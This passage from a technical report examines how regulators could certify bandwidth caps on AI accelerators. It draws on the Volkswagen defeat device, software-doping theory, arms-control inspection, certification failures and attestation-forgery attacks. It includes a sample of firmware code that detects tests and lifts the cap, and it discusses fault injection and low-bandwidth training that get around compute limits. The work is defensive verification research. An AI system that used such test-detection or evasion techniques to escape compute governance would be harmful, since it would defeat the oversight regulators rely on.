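3. Once the car had strayed outside every pair of curves, the software cleared the variable, and the engine switched to its other settings.

Early versions had no curves, and later ones had five, seven and finally ten pairs. Firmware for the Passat from December 2014 also checked the steering wheel, which hardly moves during a test on rollers. Three of its ten pairs were looser than the others, and for these the software ruled out a test if the wheel had been more than 20 degrees off centre for about a second. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions by then.

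Contag and colleagues point out that the software had to recognize every test, because high emissions in the laboratory would have lost Volkswagen the approval. Mistaking an ordinary drive for a test only reduced performance a little. The software therefore treated every drive as a test until something ruled that out.

Volkswagen's motive was partly to protect the particulate filter. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, while the rules required 120,000.

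The researchers found no evidence that car makers wrote any of the code. Bosch supplied it, and each manufacturer set constants such as the curves. If the curves were set to values that no car could match, the same code did nothing. So a hash of the code alone would not show whether the device was active.

### Why certification missed it

*EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, gives the agency's three reasons for missing the cheating. Diesels were a very small share of American cars, so the agency did not give them extra scrutiny. Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, though the rules required it to. And the EPA relied on its standard tests, which the software was built to pass.

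Since 2004 manufacturers have had to test privately owned cars at 10,000 and 50,000 miles, and the EPA tests some itself. These tests did not help, because the cars were still run on rollers through a standard cycle, where the software kept them on its clean settings.

In 2014, a West Virginia University study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, reported that Volkswagen cars emitted unexpectedly high levels of nitrogen oxides on the road. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the excess appeared in older models and in newer ones with a different exhaust treatment. The measurements did not show the cause, but they gave the EPA and California's regulator grounds to demand an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings, meant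 to run only during certification tests. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard. By January 2017 the US government's case had led to $4.3 billion in penalties and the indictment of six executives and employees.

It isn't obvious that the EPA should have suspected Volkswagen sooner. According to Fox Business' *Audit*, outside experts told the auditors that there had been no clear red flags. But the agency had known for decades that manufacturers made cars that behaved differently under test. The audit lists cases back to 1973, including one in 1974 in which Volkswagen failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. In the early 1990s, General Motors' Cadillacs used a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, and tests at that time were always run with it off.

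The EPA has since added "special testing", which varies the standard test cycles, adds new ones and uses portable instruments to measure exhaust on the road. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that these tests had caught violations by other manufacturers. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* introduces a seven-step method that outsiders can use to find suspicious changes in engine settings by testing the vehicle, without reading its code. The ICCT tried it on two Mercedes C-Class cars.

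### Searching the firmware for the trick

Road tests show that a car behaves differently outside the laboratory but not how its software tells the difference. Contag and colleagues wrote a program, CurveDiff, to find the mechanism in the firmware file itself. They could not easily run the firmware in an emulator, so CurveDiff examines the code without executing it:

1. It disassembles the file and finds the function that the controller uses to read a value off a curve.
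2. It looks for pairs of calls that look up the same quantity on two different curves, and checks whether the code then compares both results with a further value.
3. It extracts the two curves and checks whether any public test cycle fits between them. It ignores the last tenth of each cycle, because some versions changed settings shortly before a test would end.

The team ran CurveDiff on 963 firmware files from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from car tuners. It finished 924, typically in under two minutes each, and flagged 406. In 333 of the flagged files at least one pair of curves was active, and in the others the curves were set so that no car could match them. In 247 files the researchers confirmed that the result of the curve check changed how much exhaust gas went back into the engine. The flagged files covered eight years and more than a dozen models. The team tested only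 the files it could get, so the 44 per cent it flagged is not an estimate for all Volkswagen cars.

CurveDiff could find this device because the researchers had already analysed one by hand. It would miss firmware that recognised a test by speed, engine torque or air temperature. It could also miss curve comparisons spread over several functions, because it examines one function at a time.

It also could not detect a simpler device that the team found by hand in the Fiat 500X, which uses a Bosch controller too. The car's firmware had two schedules for cleaning the catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides, which Bosch's documents label "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". The homologation schedule could start a cleaning only in the first 1,600 seconds after engine start, just under 27 minutes and about as long as a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had publicly denied that its diesels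 contained any mechanism for detecting tests, and had not acknowledged this one when the study appeared.

UC San Diego quoted Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, as saying that dynamometer testing was "just not enough anymore". Reading the firmware is not enough either if the reader looks only for known tricks. Nobody has published an example of such a trick in accelerator firmware, but an evaluator can guess which signs firmware might use to detect a test.

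| Sign of a test in a car | Possible sign of a test in an accelerator |
|---|---|
| The distance travelled fits a public test cycle | Loads and pauses follow the published test plan |
| The steering wheel stays straight | Some NVLink connections lead nowhere, as on a test board |
| The engine started less than 27 minutes ago | The chip restarted within the past month |
| The air conditioning is off | Nobody has divided the chip among several customers |

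A dishonest version of the example limiter needs only two extra lines:

```
if (uptime > 30 days && neighbours >= 7)
    R = 90 GB/s;
```

Each H100 in a server of eight has seven neighbours, so the condition would eventually hold in many data centres, but not on a test board that the evaluator restarts several times a day. This limiter would pass every load and reset test described so far.

### Software doping

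Computer scientists call such behaviour software doping. *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) defines software as doped if its maker has hidden a function in it that intentionally favours some party against the interest of the user or of society. The simplest example is a printer that rejects compatible ink cartridges from other brands. *Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, 2018) explains that the owner of a device usually controls the hardware but not the software on it. The printer's owner has a reason to complain, but an operator whose accelerator exceeds its cap gains from the doping, so a regulator can't expect customer complaints to reveal it.

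Intention is hard to prove. An update that disabled iPhones with unauthorised repairs looked deliberate but turned out to be a software fault. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore leave intention out of their formal definitions and compare how a program behaves in different situations.

They treat a program S as something that takes a parameter p, such as the type of cartridge, and an input i, such as a document, and produces an output. The program is clean if, for every standard input i and any two parameters p and p′ that ought to make no difference,

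S(p)(i) = S(p′)(i)

A printer that rejects other brands fails this condition, but Volkswagen's software passes it if the standard inputs are the official tests, since it behaves properly in all of them. The researchers therefore added a condition for inputs near the standard ones. Let d measure how far apart two inputs or two outputs are, and let f give the largest difference in output that a given difference in input may cause. For every standard input i, and any other input i′,

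d(S(p)(i), S(p′)(i′)) ≤ f(d(i, i′))

They illustrate this with a toy engine whose throttle runs from 0 to 2, although the official test only goes up to 1. The honest engine's emissions are half the throttle. The doped engine's emissions are the same up to 1, but above that they are half the square of the throttle. The rule allows emissions to change by at most half as much as the throttle. When the throttle moves from 1 to 1.5, the honest engine's emissions rise by 0.25, exactly the permitted amount, while the doped engine's rise by 0.625.

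Someone has to choose the standard inputs, the distance measures and the function f. D'Argenio and colleagues call this combination a contract. If f is infinite for inputs far from the standard ones, the definition does not limit the firmware's behaviour on those inputs. A contract for accelerators should therefore cover the conditions in real data centres as well as those on a test bench.

For the example limiter, the input is the sequence of transfers that software requests. The parameter is everything about the chip's surroundings that should make no difference, such as the time since the last restart, the number of neighbours, the date and the customer. Small changes in workload or surroundings must not cause large changes in enforcement, and the token bucket supplies a number for "large". The limiter never releases more than RT + B bytes in T seconds. If data is always waiting and no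 block is bigger than the bucket, it also releases at least RT − B, because at most B tokens can be left over at the end. Two such workloads can therefore differ by at most 2B:

> If any two workloads always have data waiting, in blocks of at most 1 GB, the amounts they send off the chip in periods of equal length differ by at most 2 GB in any environment the certificate covers.

The correct limiter releases between 539 and 541 GB in a minute, whatever the job. The dishonest version releases about 5,400 GB once its condition holds, which also breaks the cap, so a tester who saw it would not need the comparison. The comparison is more useful for smaller differences. Suppose a chip sends 480 GB a minute on the test bench and 540 GB in a customer's server. Both results respect the cap, but something that shouldn't affect the limit has changed it, and the evaluator knows to look for the cause.

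The condition can also be proved. D'Argenio and colleagues use self-composition, which combines two copies of a program, each with its own variables, and proves a statement about both outputs. For the limiter, the two copies would receive the same requests and clock readings but could differ in everything else, and the proof would show that they release the same blocks. The two dishonest lines would make the proof fail, since one copy could have been running for 31 days and the other for one day. D'Argenio and colleagues demonstrate the method only on small examples like the toy engine.

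### Equipment that neither side trusts

Regulators in the Volkswagen case could trust their own instruments, but in nuclear arms control each side may suspect the other of tampering with the measuring device. Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle warheads, and inspectors want to confirm that a closed container holds one. A radiation detector could show this, but its full readings would reveal secrets of the weapon's design. Engineers have therefore developed information barriers, electronics that compare the readings with an agreed standard and show only a green or red light. The host country worries that the device secretly stores the readings, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green. Authentication is the process by which inspectors satisfy themselves that the device is genuine and shows the correct result.

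*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the same conflict in AI agreements, where the openness that lets a state show its compliance may also weaken its security. Arms-control specialists have developed three responses, mostly in research projects and exercises.

Random selection makes rigging risky. Suppose the host of a warhead inspection supplies 20 identical measuring devices, and the inspectors randomly pick one to use and five to take home and dismantle. If the host has rigged all 20, the inspectors will find out, provided that dismantling reveals the rigging. If it has rigged one, the inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of using that one. The host does best by rigging three, which gives it an 8 per cent chance that the inspectors use a rigged device and dismantle only unrigged ones, but also a 60 per cent chance that they dismantle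 at least one rigged device. The inspectors have to take their five before the measurement, because the host won't let a device leave after it has been near a warhead.

Joint sealing protects the chosen device until it is used. Each side attaches its own seal, and they store the device where neither can go alone. A seal shows whether somebody has opened the device, as long as nobody can copy the seal, but it doesn't prevent tampering.

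Simple electronics make the device easier to examine. The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with only a few thousand transistors. The chip's makers could not have planned a backdoor for an arms inspection decades later, and enthusiasts have since photographed and traced its circuits.

Nobody can make an accelerator that simple, but the instrument that measures it can be much simpler. To check a bandwidth cap, it has to count bytes and keep time but never store the data, which protects the operator's secrets. It does need modern circuits to keep up with a 50 GB/s link. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the "severe security challenges" of relying on features inside the chip. They suggest placing monitoring devices vetted by both sides on the links between chips. Both sides could choose and seal these devices the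 way arms inspectors do.

### Testing chips from the field

An evaluator who tests only chips that the vendor supplies can't know whether the vendor prepared them specially. The evaluator should draw serial numbers at random from a register of chips in use and arrive without notice. If 1 per cent of the fleet differs from the certified design, a random sample of 299 chips has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. If only one chip in a thousand differs, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. If two inspectors spend half a day on each chip, the smaller sample takes about 300 person-days, not counting the operators' lost computing time.

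How inspectors test a chip matters more than how many they test. If they unplug it and take it to a laboratory, its time since restart resets to zero and it loses its connection to neighbouring chips, so the dishonest limiter enforces the cap again. Testing privately owned cars on rollers was the same mistake. Inspectors should measure the chip in place, without restarting it, by counting what arrives at the neighbouring chips.

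Inserting a protocol analyser usually requires a restart, so the evaluator could have analysers installed and jointly sealed in some servers from the start and leave them there for months. Because firmware might detect an analyser on the link, other servers could carry identical housings with nothing recording inside.

Field tests miss chips that are not on the register. They also miss firmware that drops the cap only after a secret command, because ordinary use never includes that command and nobody could find it by trial and error, as with the 64-bit trigger number.

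### Making tests look like ordinary work

A test should be hard to tell from a customer's job. The evaluator can use the normal driver, connect all the neighbours and run ordinary training software written for chips without a cap. That software will try to send more than 10 GB/s, so the evaluator doesn't need a special test program. To find out which sign of a test the firmware responds to, the evaluator changes one condition at a time, such as the number of neighbours or the date the host reports, and compares the amounts sent.

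Secret tests are less fair to vendors, because a vendor can't easily dispute a test it can't repeat. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" as a best practice for verification. The evaluator could publish the method and pass mark in advance, draw the loads and times at random after the vendor has submitted the firmware, and reveal them after the test.

Long tests are expensive. Running one server of eight GPUs for 30 days takes 5,760 chip-hours, and the test would expose the dishonest limiter only after that. A vendor who expected a 30-day test could make the firmware wait 60 days, or until a fixed date after the evaluation. Disguised tests therefore work best alongside a search of the code, which could reveal the waiting period.

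### Searching for unexplained inputs

The evaluator's list of everything that can change the outcome also helps reveal a hidden trigger. The example limiter needs the block's size, the token count, the clock, R and B. It doesn't need the time since restart, the number of neighbours, the temperature, the date or the chip's serial number, so any of these on the list needs an explanation. Unlike CurveDiff, this search doesn't require knowing the trick in advance. Contag and colleagues suggest a similar analysis for cars as future work, following data from the sensors to the code that controls emissions.

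Most of the work is in the first analysis, because the evaluator needs readable code and an understanding of the hardware registers. Later versions take less time if a program can list the inputs again and report only the changes. The search can miss an indirect link through a permitted input. For example, if the power-management firmware made the clock run ten times too fast after 30 days, the limiter would still read only the clock, but its tokens would arrive at 90 GB/s. The evaluator therefore has to check the sources of the permitted inputs too.

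### Failing unexplained code

Some code will remain that the evaluator can't explain. This code should count against the certificate until the vendor explains or removes it, because otherwise a dishonest vendor could benefit from making its code hard to understand.

US emissions law already works partly this way. Manufacturers must disclose every part of a car's design that senses conditions such as temperature or speed and changes the emission controls in response. If such a part makes the controls less effective in normal driving, it is illegal unless it meets one of four exceptions, such as protecting the engine from damage. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer meant to cheat, which is sensible because, according to the EPA, some illegal parts result from poor design or misunderstanding.

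The evaluator must be able to test the vendor's explanation of a routine, because a routine's name can mislead. The name "acoustic condition" sounded harmless, and the Huawei centre found unsafe functions with safe-sounding names. If the vendor says that a routine prevents overheating, the evaluator can heat the chip, watch whether the routine runs, and ask for a build without it to see whether the cap changes.

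Complying with the rule takes honest vendors time, because old firmware contains code whose authors have left, and some of that code may belong to suppliers. Moving the limiter into a small core, as one would for a proof, would reduce the work.

The rule can't catch a deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake. A vendor could plant the mismatched counters that let the example limiter sustain 11.7 GB/s. Each line would have an innocent explanation, and if somebody noticed the flaw, the vendor could apologise and fix it. A proof or a load test would still expose the flaw, because neither depends on what the programmer intended.

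## How a certified property fails in use

An evaluator can follow every step correctly, certify the bandwidth cap and still be wrong about a chip three years later. The evaluated code may contain a flaw that nobody noticed, or the chip may stop running that code. Its attestation report may be forged, or its circuits may misbehave. The cap may even hold but fail to stop people from training large models. No accelerator has yet had a certified property for long enough to provide examples, so most of the documented cases come from security chips, server processors and phone GPUs.

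### A flaw that the evaluation missed

Vendors have had security products certified under the Common Criteria, an international standard, for more than two decades. The vendor states what its product does, an accredited laboratory examines one version in one configuration against that statement, and a national agency reviews the work. The standard grades the rigour of an evaluation from EAL1 to EAL7, with a plus sign for extra requirements. A separate scale, AVA_VAN, runs from 1 to 5 and rises with the strength of the attacker the laboratory assumes when looking for vulnerabilities.

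The German chip maker Infineon supplied certified security chips with a software library that generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and signing. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and the method is secure only if nobody can work out those primes. Infineon's library chose primes with a recognisable structure, so an attacker could compute the private key from the public key alone, a flaw that became known as ROCA. CROCS's *Public disclosure*, by a laboratory at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic that helped discover the flaw, puts the worst-case cost of breaking a 2,048-bit key at about $40,000 of rented computing. Infineon's chips had contained the flaw since at least 2012. The researchers found it in January 2017 and published it in October, after giving the company eight months to prepare. According to *ROCA* (2017), a commentary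 by the security company RSA, the smart-card chip had an EAL5+ certificate and the version for computers, called a TPM, had EAL4+.

Researchers found the ROCA flaw without opening a chip, from the statistics of a large number of smart card keys they had collected for an earlier study. Any evaluator who thought of such a test could have run it with a card reader.

In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library. It affects ECDSA, a common type of digital signature. The duration of one step in the calculation depended on a secret number, so an attacker with the chip in hand and expensive equipment could recover the signing key. NinjaLab writes that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025) lists the level as AVA_VAN.5, the top of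 the scale, for Infineon's security controllers and AVA_VAN.4 for its TPMs. Infineon corrected the library, and heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's information security agency had to be certified again. Roche lists no corrected version for the oldest family of affected chips, which accounts for 41 certification reports.

Version 1.02.013 of Infineon's software is among the releases affected by both ROCA and EUCLEAK, so EUCLEAK remained for another seven years after ROCA, despite whatever scrutiny followed. A proof that the code computes correct signatures would not have revealed EUCLEAK either, because the signatures were correct. This matters for accelerators because they sign their attestation reports with a key kept in the chip. If the signing code had such a flaw, an operator, who has physical access to the chip, could extract the key.

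In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) matched 5,356 Common Criteria certificates against the US database of known vulnerabilities and found at least one vulnerability for 362 of them. Of these vulnerabilities, 59 per cent became public after the certification date. The rest were already public by then, and one vendor fixed three of those only in an update three years later. Products with higher assurance levels had less severe vulnerabilities (a rank correlation of −0.28) but hardly fewer (−0.02). The counts are probably too low, because the matching was conservative and smart-card makers seldom report to this database.

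Patel (2026), a former product evaluator at an accredited US laboratory, argues in *SoK* that evaluations miss flaws because a standard can prescribe steps for testing a known function but not for finding an unknown flaw. In many evaluations, the laboratory searches public sources for known vulnerabilities and tries those that might apply, assuming an attacker with limited time and ordinary equipment. Patel recalls a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated with a paperclip. Even an evaluator who has to assess only one property must search for flaws in the code that signs the attestation reports, because that code is part of the trusted base.

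Once a flaw is public, someone has to work out which certified products contain it. Estonia's identity cards used a library with the ROCA flaw. A memo about the flaw went to all EU governments on 20 June 2017, but it named other products and a company that had built Infineon's chip into its own system. Estonia's cards contained a different certified chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with the cards. Janovsky and colleagues later linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that refer to those 16.

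A vendor would probably reuse the example limiter's code in the same way, in firmware for several chips and many releases. Each certificate should list the components and their versions, so that a regulator who learns of a flaw in the limiter can find every affected hash the same day. If no one has announced a flaw, the sign that the evaluator missed one is a chip that reports the right hash but sends more than 10 GB in a second. The evaluator should also repeat the analysis periodically with newer tools, since the flaws in Infineon's library could have been found at any time.

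### Code that nobody examined

A sound evaluation doesn't help if the chip runs firmware other than the version evaluated. Suppose that release 11 has the 32-bit counter flaw and release 12, the certified one, corrects it. The vendor's signature on release 11 remains valid, so an operator can reinstall that release, whose limiter lets through 11.7 GB/s. The chip's rollback protection can prevent this by refusing older versions. A verifier can also detect the reinstalled release if it accepts only the hashes of certified releases, not every hash the vendor has signed.

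That strictness also applies to signed builds that a vendor never meant to release. In March 2021, NVIDIA accidentally published a development driver that disabled the cryptocurrency-mining limiter on its RTX 3060 graphics card, weeks after the card launched. Rollback protection does not block a build like this because it is newer than the certified one.

An attestation report can also be out of date. The chip hashes its firmware while loading it, and if somebody overwrites the firmware in memory afterwards, the report still shows the old hash. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) analyses this problem for Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. The host's driver loads the control processor's firmware, and nothing checks its signature. Other researchers had used this gap to install altered firmware that copied protected data out at more than 40 MB/s and could change an AI model's results while the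 GPU appeared to work normally.

The H100 does check signatures, but Hasan points out that an attacker might swap the code between verifying it and running it. In his design, the most privileged part of the phone's main processor verifies the signature, rejects old versions and locks the memory against writing in one uninterruptible sequence. The check added 1.34 milliseconds on average in a software emulation, not on a Mali chip. For the example limiter, the evaluator would have to confirm that the GSP's memory stays locked for as long as the chip runs. Otherwise, the chip's traffic could break the certified limit even though the firmware's hash is correct.

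The signature check may be weak. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. Altered microcode could therefore load as if AMD had signed it. SHA-384 has no such known weakness, but a chip may use one hash function in its attestation report and another in an older part of its boot process, so the evaluator has to examine each signature check.

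Most departures from the certified version will be innocent. Patel notes that when a vendor publishes a security patch, an operator can either install it and stop running the certified version, or keep the certified version and its known vulnerability. Settings can also change, sometimes after a restart, so laboratories that test network equipment restart it and check that each setting is still in force. A verifier detects a new firmware hash at the next report, but it detects a lost setting only if the chip measures that setting.

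### Forged attestation reports

These checks mostly depend on the attestation report being genuine. In 2025 researchers published three attacks on confidential computing in which they placed a small device on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue) and Battering RAM (KU Leuven and Birmingham) targeted servers with older DDR4 memory. On 28 October the WireTap group announced TEE.fail, which works on newer DDR5 memory and therefore affects Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The processors encrypt what they store in memory, but the same data in the same place always gives the same encrypted result. With equipment costing about $1,000, the researchers used this to recover secrets, including keys that sign attestation reports.

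*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post for Ethereum researchers, reports that the TEE.fail team forged a TDX report that contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. A verifier that also compared the measurements with reference values would have rejected that report, but a forger who has the signing key can fill in the correct values just as easily.

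SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that their attack "also breaks GPU attestation". NVIDIA's verifier runs inside the customer's protected virtual machine, which depends on the server's processor. A regulator should therefore have the GPU's signed report sent to its own computer and check the signature there, rather than accept a verifier's result from the operator's server. The check then depends on the key inside the GPU, which is harder to reach, partly because the H100's main memory is in the same package as its processor.

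Intel and AMD both replied that they don't defend against attacks of this kind. Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, and had given the same answer to an earlier attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. For Battering RAM, the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the vulnerability, and SecurityWeek reports that Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

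Those replies make sense for a cloud customer, who can choose a provider with guarded buildings. They are of little use to a regulator, because the operator it distrusts owns the building and employs the guards. Vendors can choose to go further. In December 2025 AMD released fixes for a flaw that might let someone with physical access run their own code on its security processor, although it considered the attack outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists a "platform info bit" beside each fix, apparently so that others can check whether a machine has the fix.

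Attackers don't always need physical access. In April 2026, Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, an attack on AMD's server processors that exploits how they route memory traffic during start-up and can forge attestation reports. The researchers say it succeeds every time and requires only control of the host's software.

A well-made forgery looks the same as a real report, so inspectors need other evidence, such as one chip identity reporting from two places, or a chip that has been reporting for months but can't be found. To check, inspectors visit the site, disconnect the server from outside networks so that no distant chip can answer for it, and ask the chip to sign a fresh random number. They then look for added hardware and measure the traffic on site.

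### Faults in the hardware

The proof of the limiter relies on the processor carrying out every instruction correctly. An attacker can cause errors by disturbing the chip's voltage or shining a laser on it at the right moment, which engineers call glitching or fault injection. Zabrocki and Matrosov's 2021 attack on an NVIDIA chip worked this way.

How much a fault helps an operator depends on what it affects. If the processor skips the subtraction for one block, the operator gains at most 1 GB, the largest block the bucket allows, and needs another fault to gain more. A fault that changes the stored refill rate lasts until the next reset. If the rate is stored in bytes per second, flipping the bit worth about 68.7 billion from 0 to 1 raises it from 9 GB/s to 77.7 GB/s without changing the firmware hash.

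The vendor can reduce the danger by storing the rate twice in different forms, comparing the copies before every use and closing the links if they disagree. It can also have the processor make each release decision twice, with a random delay in between. Petrie also relies on having thousands of security blocks spread over the chip, each checking licences at unpredictable times. An attacker would have to glitch thousands of separate circuits, and sensors in the blocks could clear the usage allowance if they detected an attempt. Nobody has built this design. A limiter on the GSP doesn't have the protection of many separate circuits, because one processor makes the whole decision.

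Software alone can sometimes make hardware misbehave. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes an undocumented configuration bit in its processors. The program that manages virtual machines could set this bit and corrupt the stack pointer, which a protected virtual machine on the same processor core needed to keep track of its work. AMD attributed the flaw to inadequate access controls and released mitigations. Accelerator registers that nobody outside the vendor understands could have similar flaws, which is another reason to keep them on the evaluator's list.

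Ageing or defective circuits can also flip bits without any attacker. In all these cases, the sign is that one chip behaves differently from others with the same hash, with odd bursts of traffic, unexplained resets or a rising error count. Before certification, the evaluator can induce faults in a few sample chips and check whether the links close. Afterwards, a regulator that collects traffic measurements from many chips can look for outliers.

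### A cap that holds while training goes on

The H800 shows that a communication limit can work on every chip and still not prevent the training of a leading model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, despite their reduced NVLink rate of 400 GB/s. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report puts the final training run at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on those chips. This is the company's own figure and excludes earlier experiments.

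DeepSeek's engineers explained how they designed around the H800's slower links. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, a word or part of a word. Because the parameters are spread over many servers, the tokens' data has to travel between them. The engineers sent each token to at most four servers and overlapped communication with computing, so the chips rarely waited. They also set aside 20 of the 132 main computing units on each H800 to move data. In a 2025 paper, they added that they had compensated for the slower NVLink by giving each eight-GPU server eight network cards of 400 gigabits per second.

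The reduced rate therefore forced DeepSeek to do a good deal of engineering and give up perhaps 15 per cent of each chip's computing units, but the run went ahead. The limit was also mild. If half of the 400 GB/s is outgoing capacity, an H800 can send 20 times as much as the example's cap allows.

Other developers have reduced how much communication training needs. Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, the best-known method, in 2023. Several groups of chips each train a copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then exchange the accumulated changes and average them. In tests on small models with eight groups, this matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. In January 2025 the researchers described a streaming version, which exchanges the model a part at a time so the connection carries a steady flow instead of large bursts. They reported similar quality for models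 with billions of parameters at about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

In Scher and Thiergart's example, pods need 131 GB/s for ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B. With these methods, that would fall to an average of 0.26 GB/s if the pods exchanged data only once every 500 steps. A single chip could send 34 times that under the example limiter. Scher and Thiergart's limit of 125 KB/s for a whole pod would still be too low for this training, since it is about 2,000 times lower than the new requirement.

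By 2026 people had trained sizeable models over ordinary internet connections. In late 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread over three continents. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware could take part in its training. In March 2026 its developers described it as the largest run of its kind. The table estimates computation with a common rule of thumb that multiplies the number of parameters in use by the number of training tokens, then by six.

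| Model | Chips | Operations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | On three continents, linked over the internet | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Volunteers' machines, linked over the internet | 5 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s in one cluster | 3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | About 16,000 H100s in one cluster | 4 × 10^25 |

Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and about an eightieth of Llama's total. The largest training runs over the internet grew roughly eightfold in the 16 months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. Ansari cites an estimate that computation for leading models doubles about every six months, which would be a sixfold increase over the same period. This thin evidence suggests that internet training has kept pace with the leading models without catching up. But volunteers have few chips,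 and a company with several data centres full of capped chips could attempt a much larger run.

These methods reduce communication between groups of chips but not within a group. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of Covenant-72B needs 144 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory, so several chips have to share each copy and constantly exchange intermediate results. A strict communication cap on every chip would still slow that exchange a lot. Developers could more easily use DiLoCo and its successors to get around a cap that applies only between buildings, unless it is as low as the one Scher and Thiergart suggest.

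Most signs that a bandwidth cap is becoming ineffective are public, such as papers on training over slow links or a strong model from a developer known to have only capped chips. Whoever wrote the rule can check by repeating the original bandwidth calculation about every six months, using the most bandwidth-efficient published method and adding a wide margin for unpublished ones.

### Complete logs that can't identify training

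Logging can fail to serve its purpose in a similar way. Suppose every chip in a cluster of 1,000 H100s keeps a flawless record, and the records for one month add up to 2.6 × 10^24 operations, about the most such a cluster could do. Four months of this in a single training run would pass the EU threshold. Answering customers' questions could produce the same total, because both kinds of work consist mostly of matrix multiplication. If each record has only a number, a time and a limit on operations, the regulator can't tell which kind of work the chips did.

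Other measurements help only partly. Ansari notes that software for recognising training from a cluster's power and network use becomes less accurate when a developer splits the training among several cloud providers. Power use alone is a poor guide. Training the BLOOM language model drew about 150 kW on average, and a weather or chemistry simulation of the same size could look similar. Ansari found no published figures on how often power readings would cause false alarms.

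The definition of the regulated activity may be just as big a problem. A developer can use a lot of computing power to generate text with one model and then train a smaller model on that text, a method called distillation. A log may correctly record the text generation as ordinary use, even though it contributed to the new model. Ansari lists distillation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) among the ways to stay below a computation threshold.

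A certified property can fail in use when auditors sample the chip's records and cannot agree on which ones the rule covers. To test for this in advance, the evaluator can run a mixture of known workloads, some disguised, and give the auditors only the logs. If they can't pick out the training runs, the chip has to record more, such as the hash of each program and the identities of the chips that exchanged data. Operators will object, with some reason, that these records reveal their methods.

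### Assumptions and the signs that they have failed

| Assumption | Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The examined code has no flaw that affects the property | A flaw comes to light years later, as with ROCA and EUCLEAK | A published finding, or a chip with the right hash that exceeds the cap | Repeat the analysis with new tools; keep a list of components for every certified hash |
| The chip loads the examined version | Somebody installs an older version or a development build | A version number that falls, or a hash outside the certified list | Accept only certified hashes; make the chip refuse older versions |
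| The code stays as it was when the chip loaded it | Somebody changes it in memory | The right hash with the wrong traffic | Lock the memory; measure traffic in place |
| Settings stay as certified | A restart or an administrator changes them | A new settings hash, if the chip measures the setting | Include every relevant setting in the measurement |
| The attestation report comes from the chip it names | Somebody obtains a signing key or controls the verifier | One identity in two places, or a chip that inspectors can't find | Verify on the regulator's computer; visit without notice |
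| The hardware behaves as the proof assumes | A fault skips an instruction or changes a stored value | One chip behaves differently from others with the same hash | Induce faults in sample chips; store critical values twice |
| A cap of this size prevents large training runs | Developers train with less communication | Strong models trained on capped chips or over slow links | Recalculate the limit regularly |
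| The log distinguishes the work that the rule covers | Records are complete but look alike | Auditors can't agree on which records count | Test auditors on logs from known and disguised workloads |

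## Issuing the certificate and keeping it valid

If one of these assumptions fails, a regulator has to find every certificate that relied on it and decide what to do about the chips in use. That only works if the certificate lists its assumptions, along with several other things that a signed hash would leave out. For the example limiter, the entries might read as follows:

| Entry | Example limiter |
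|---|---|
| Subject | Chip model; firmware hash H; settings hash C; hashes of all firmware with higher privilege; version of the attestation report format |
| Property | At most 10 × 10^9 bytes over NVLink and PCIe combined in any one-second period, from the first moment the chip can send data |
| Assumptions | Confidential mode is on; nobody has applied a debug token; the clock doesn't run fast; nobody opens the chip |
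| Methods and depth | Code read, in source or binary; theorems proved; tests run, on how many chips and for how long; everything left unexamined |
| Open findings | For example, a malformed command that stops all traffic but can't raise the limit |
| Evaluator | Who did the work, who paid for it and who checked it |
| Expiry | 12 months after issue |
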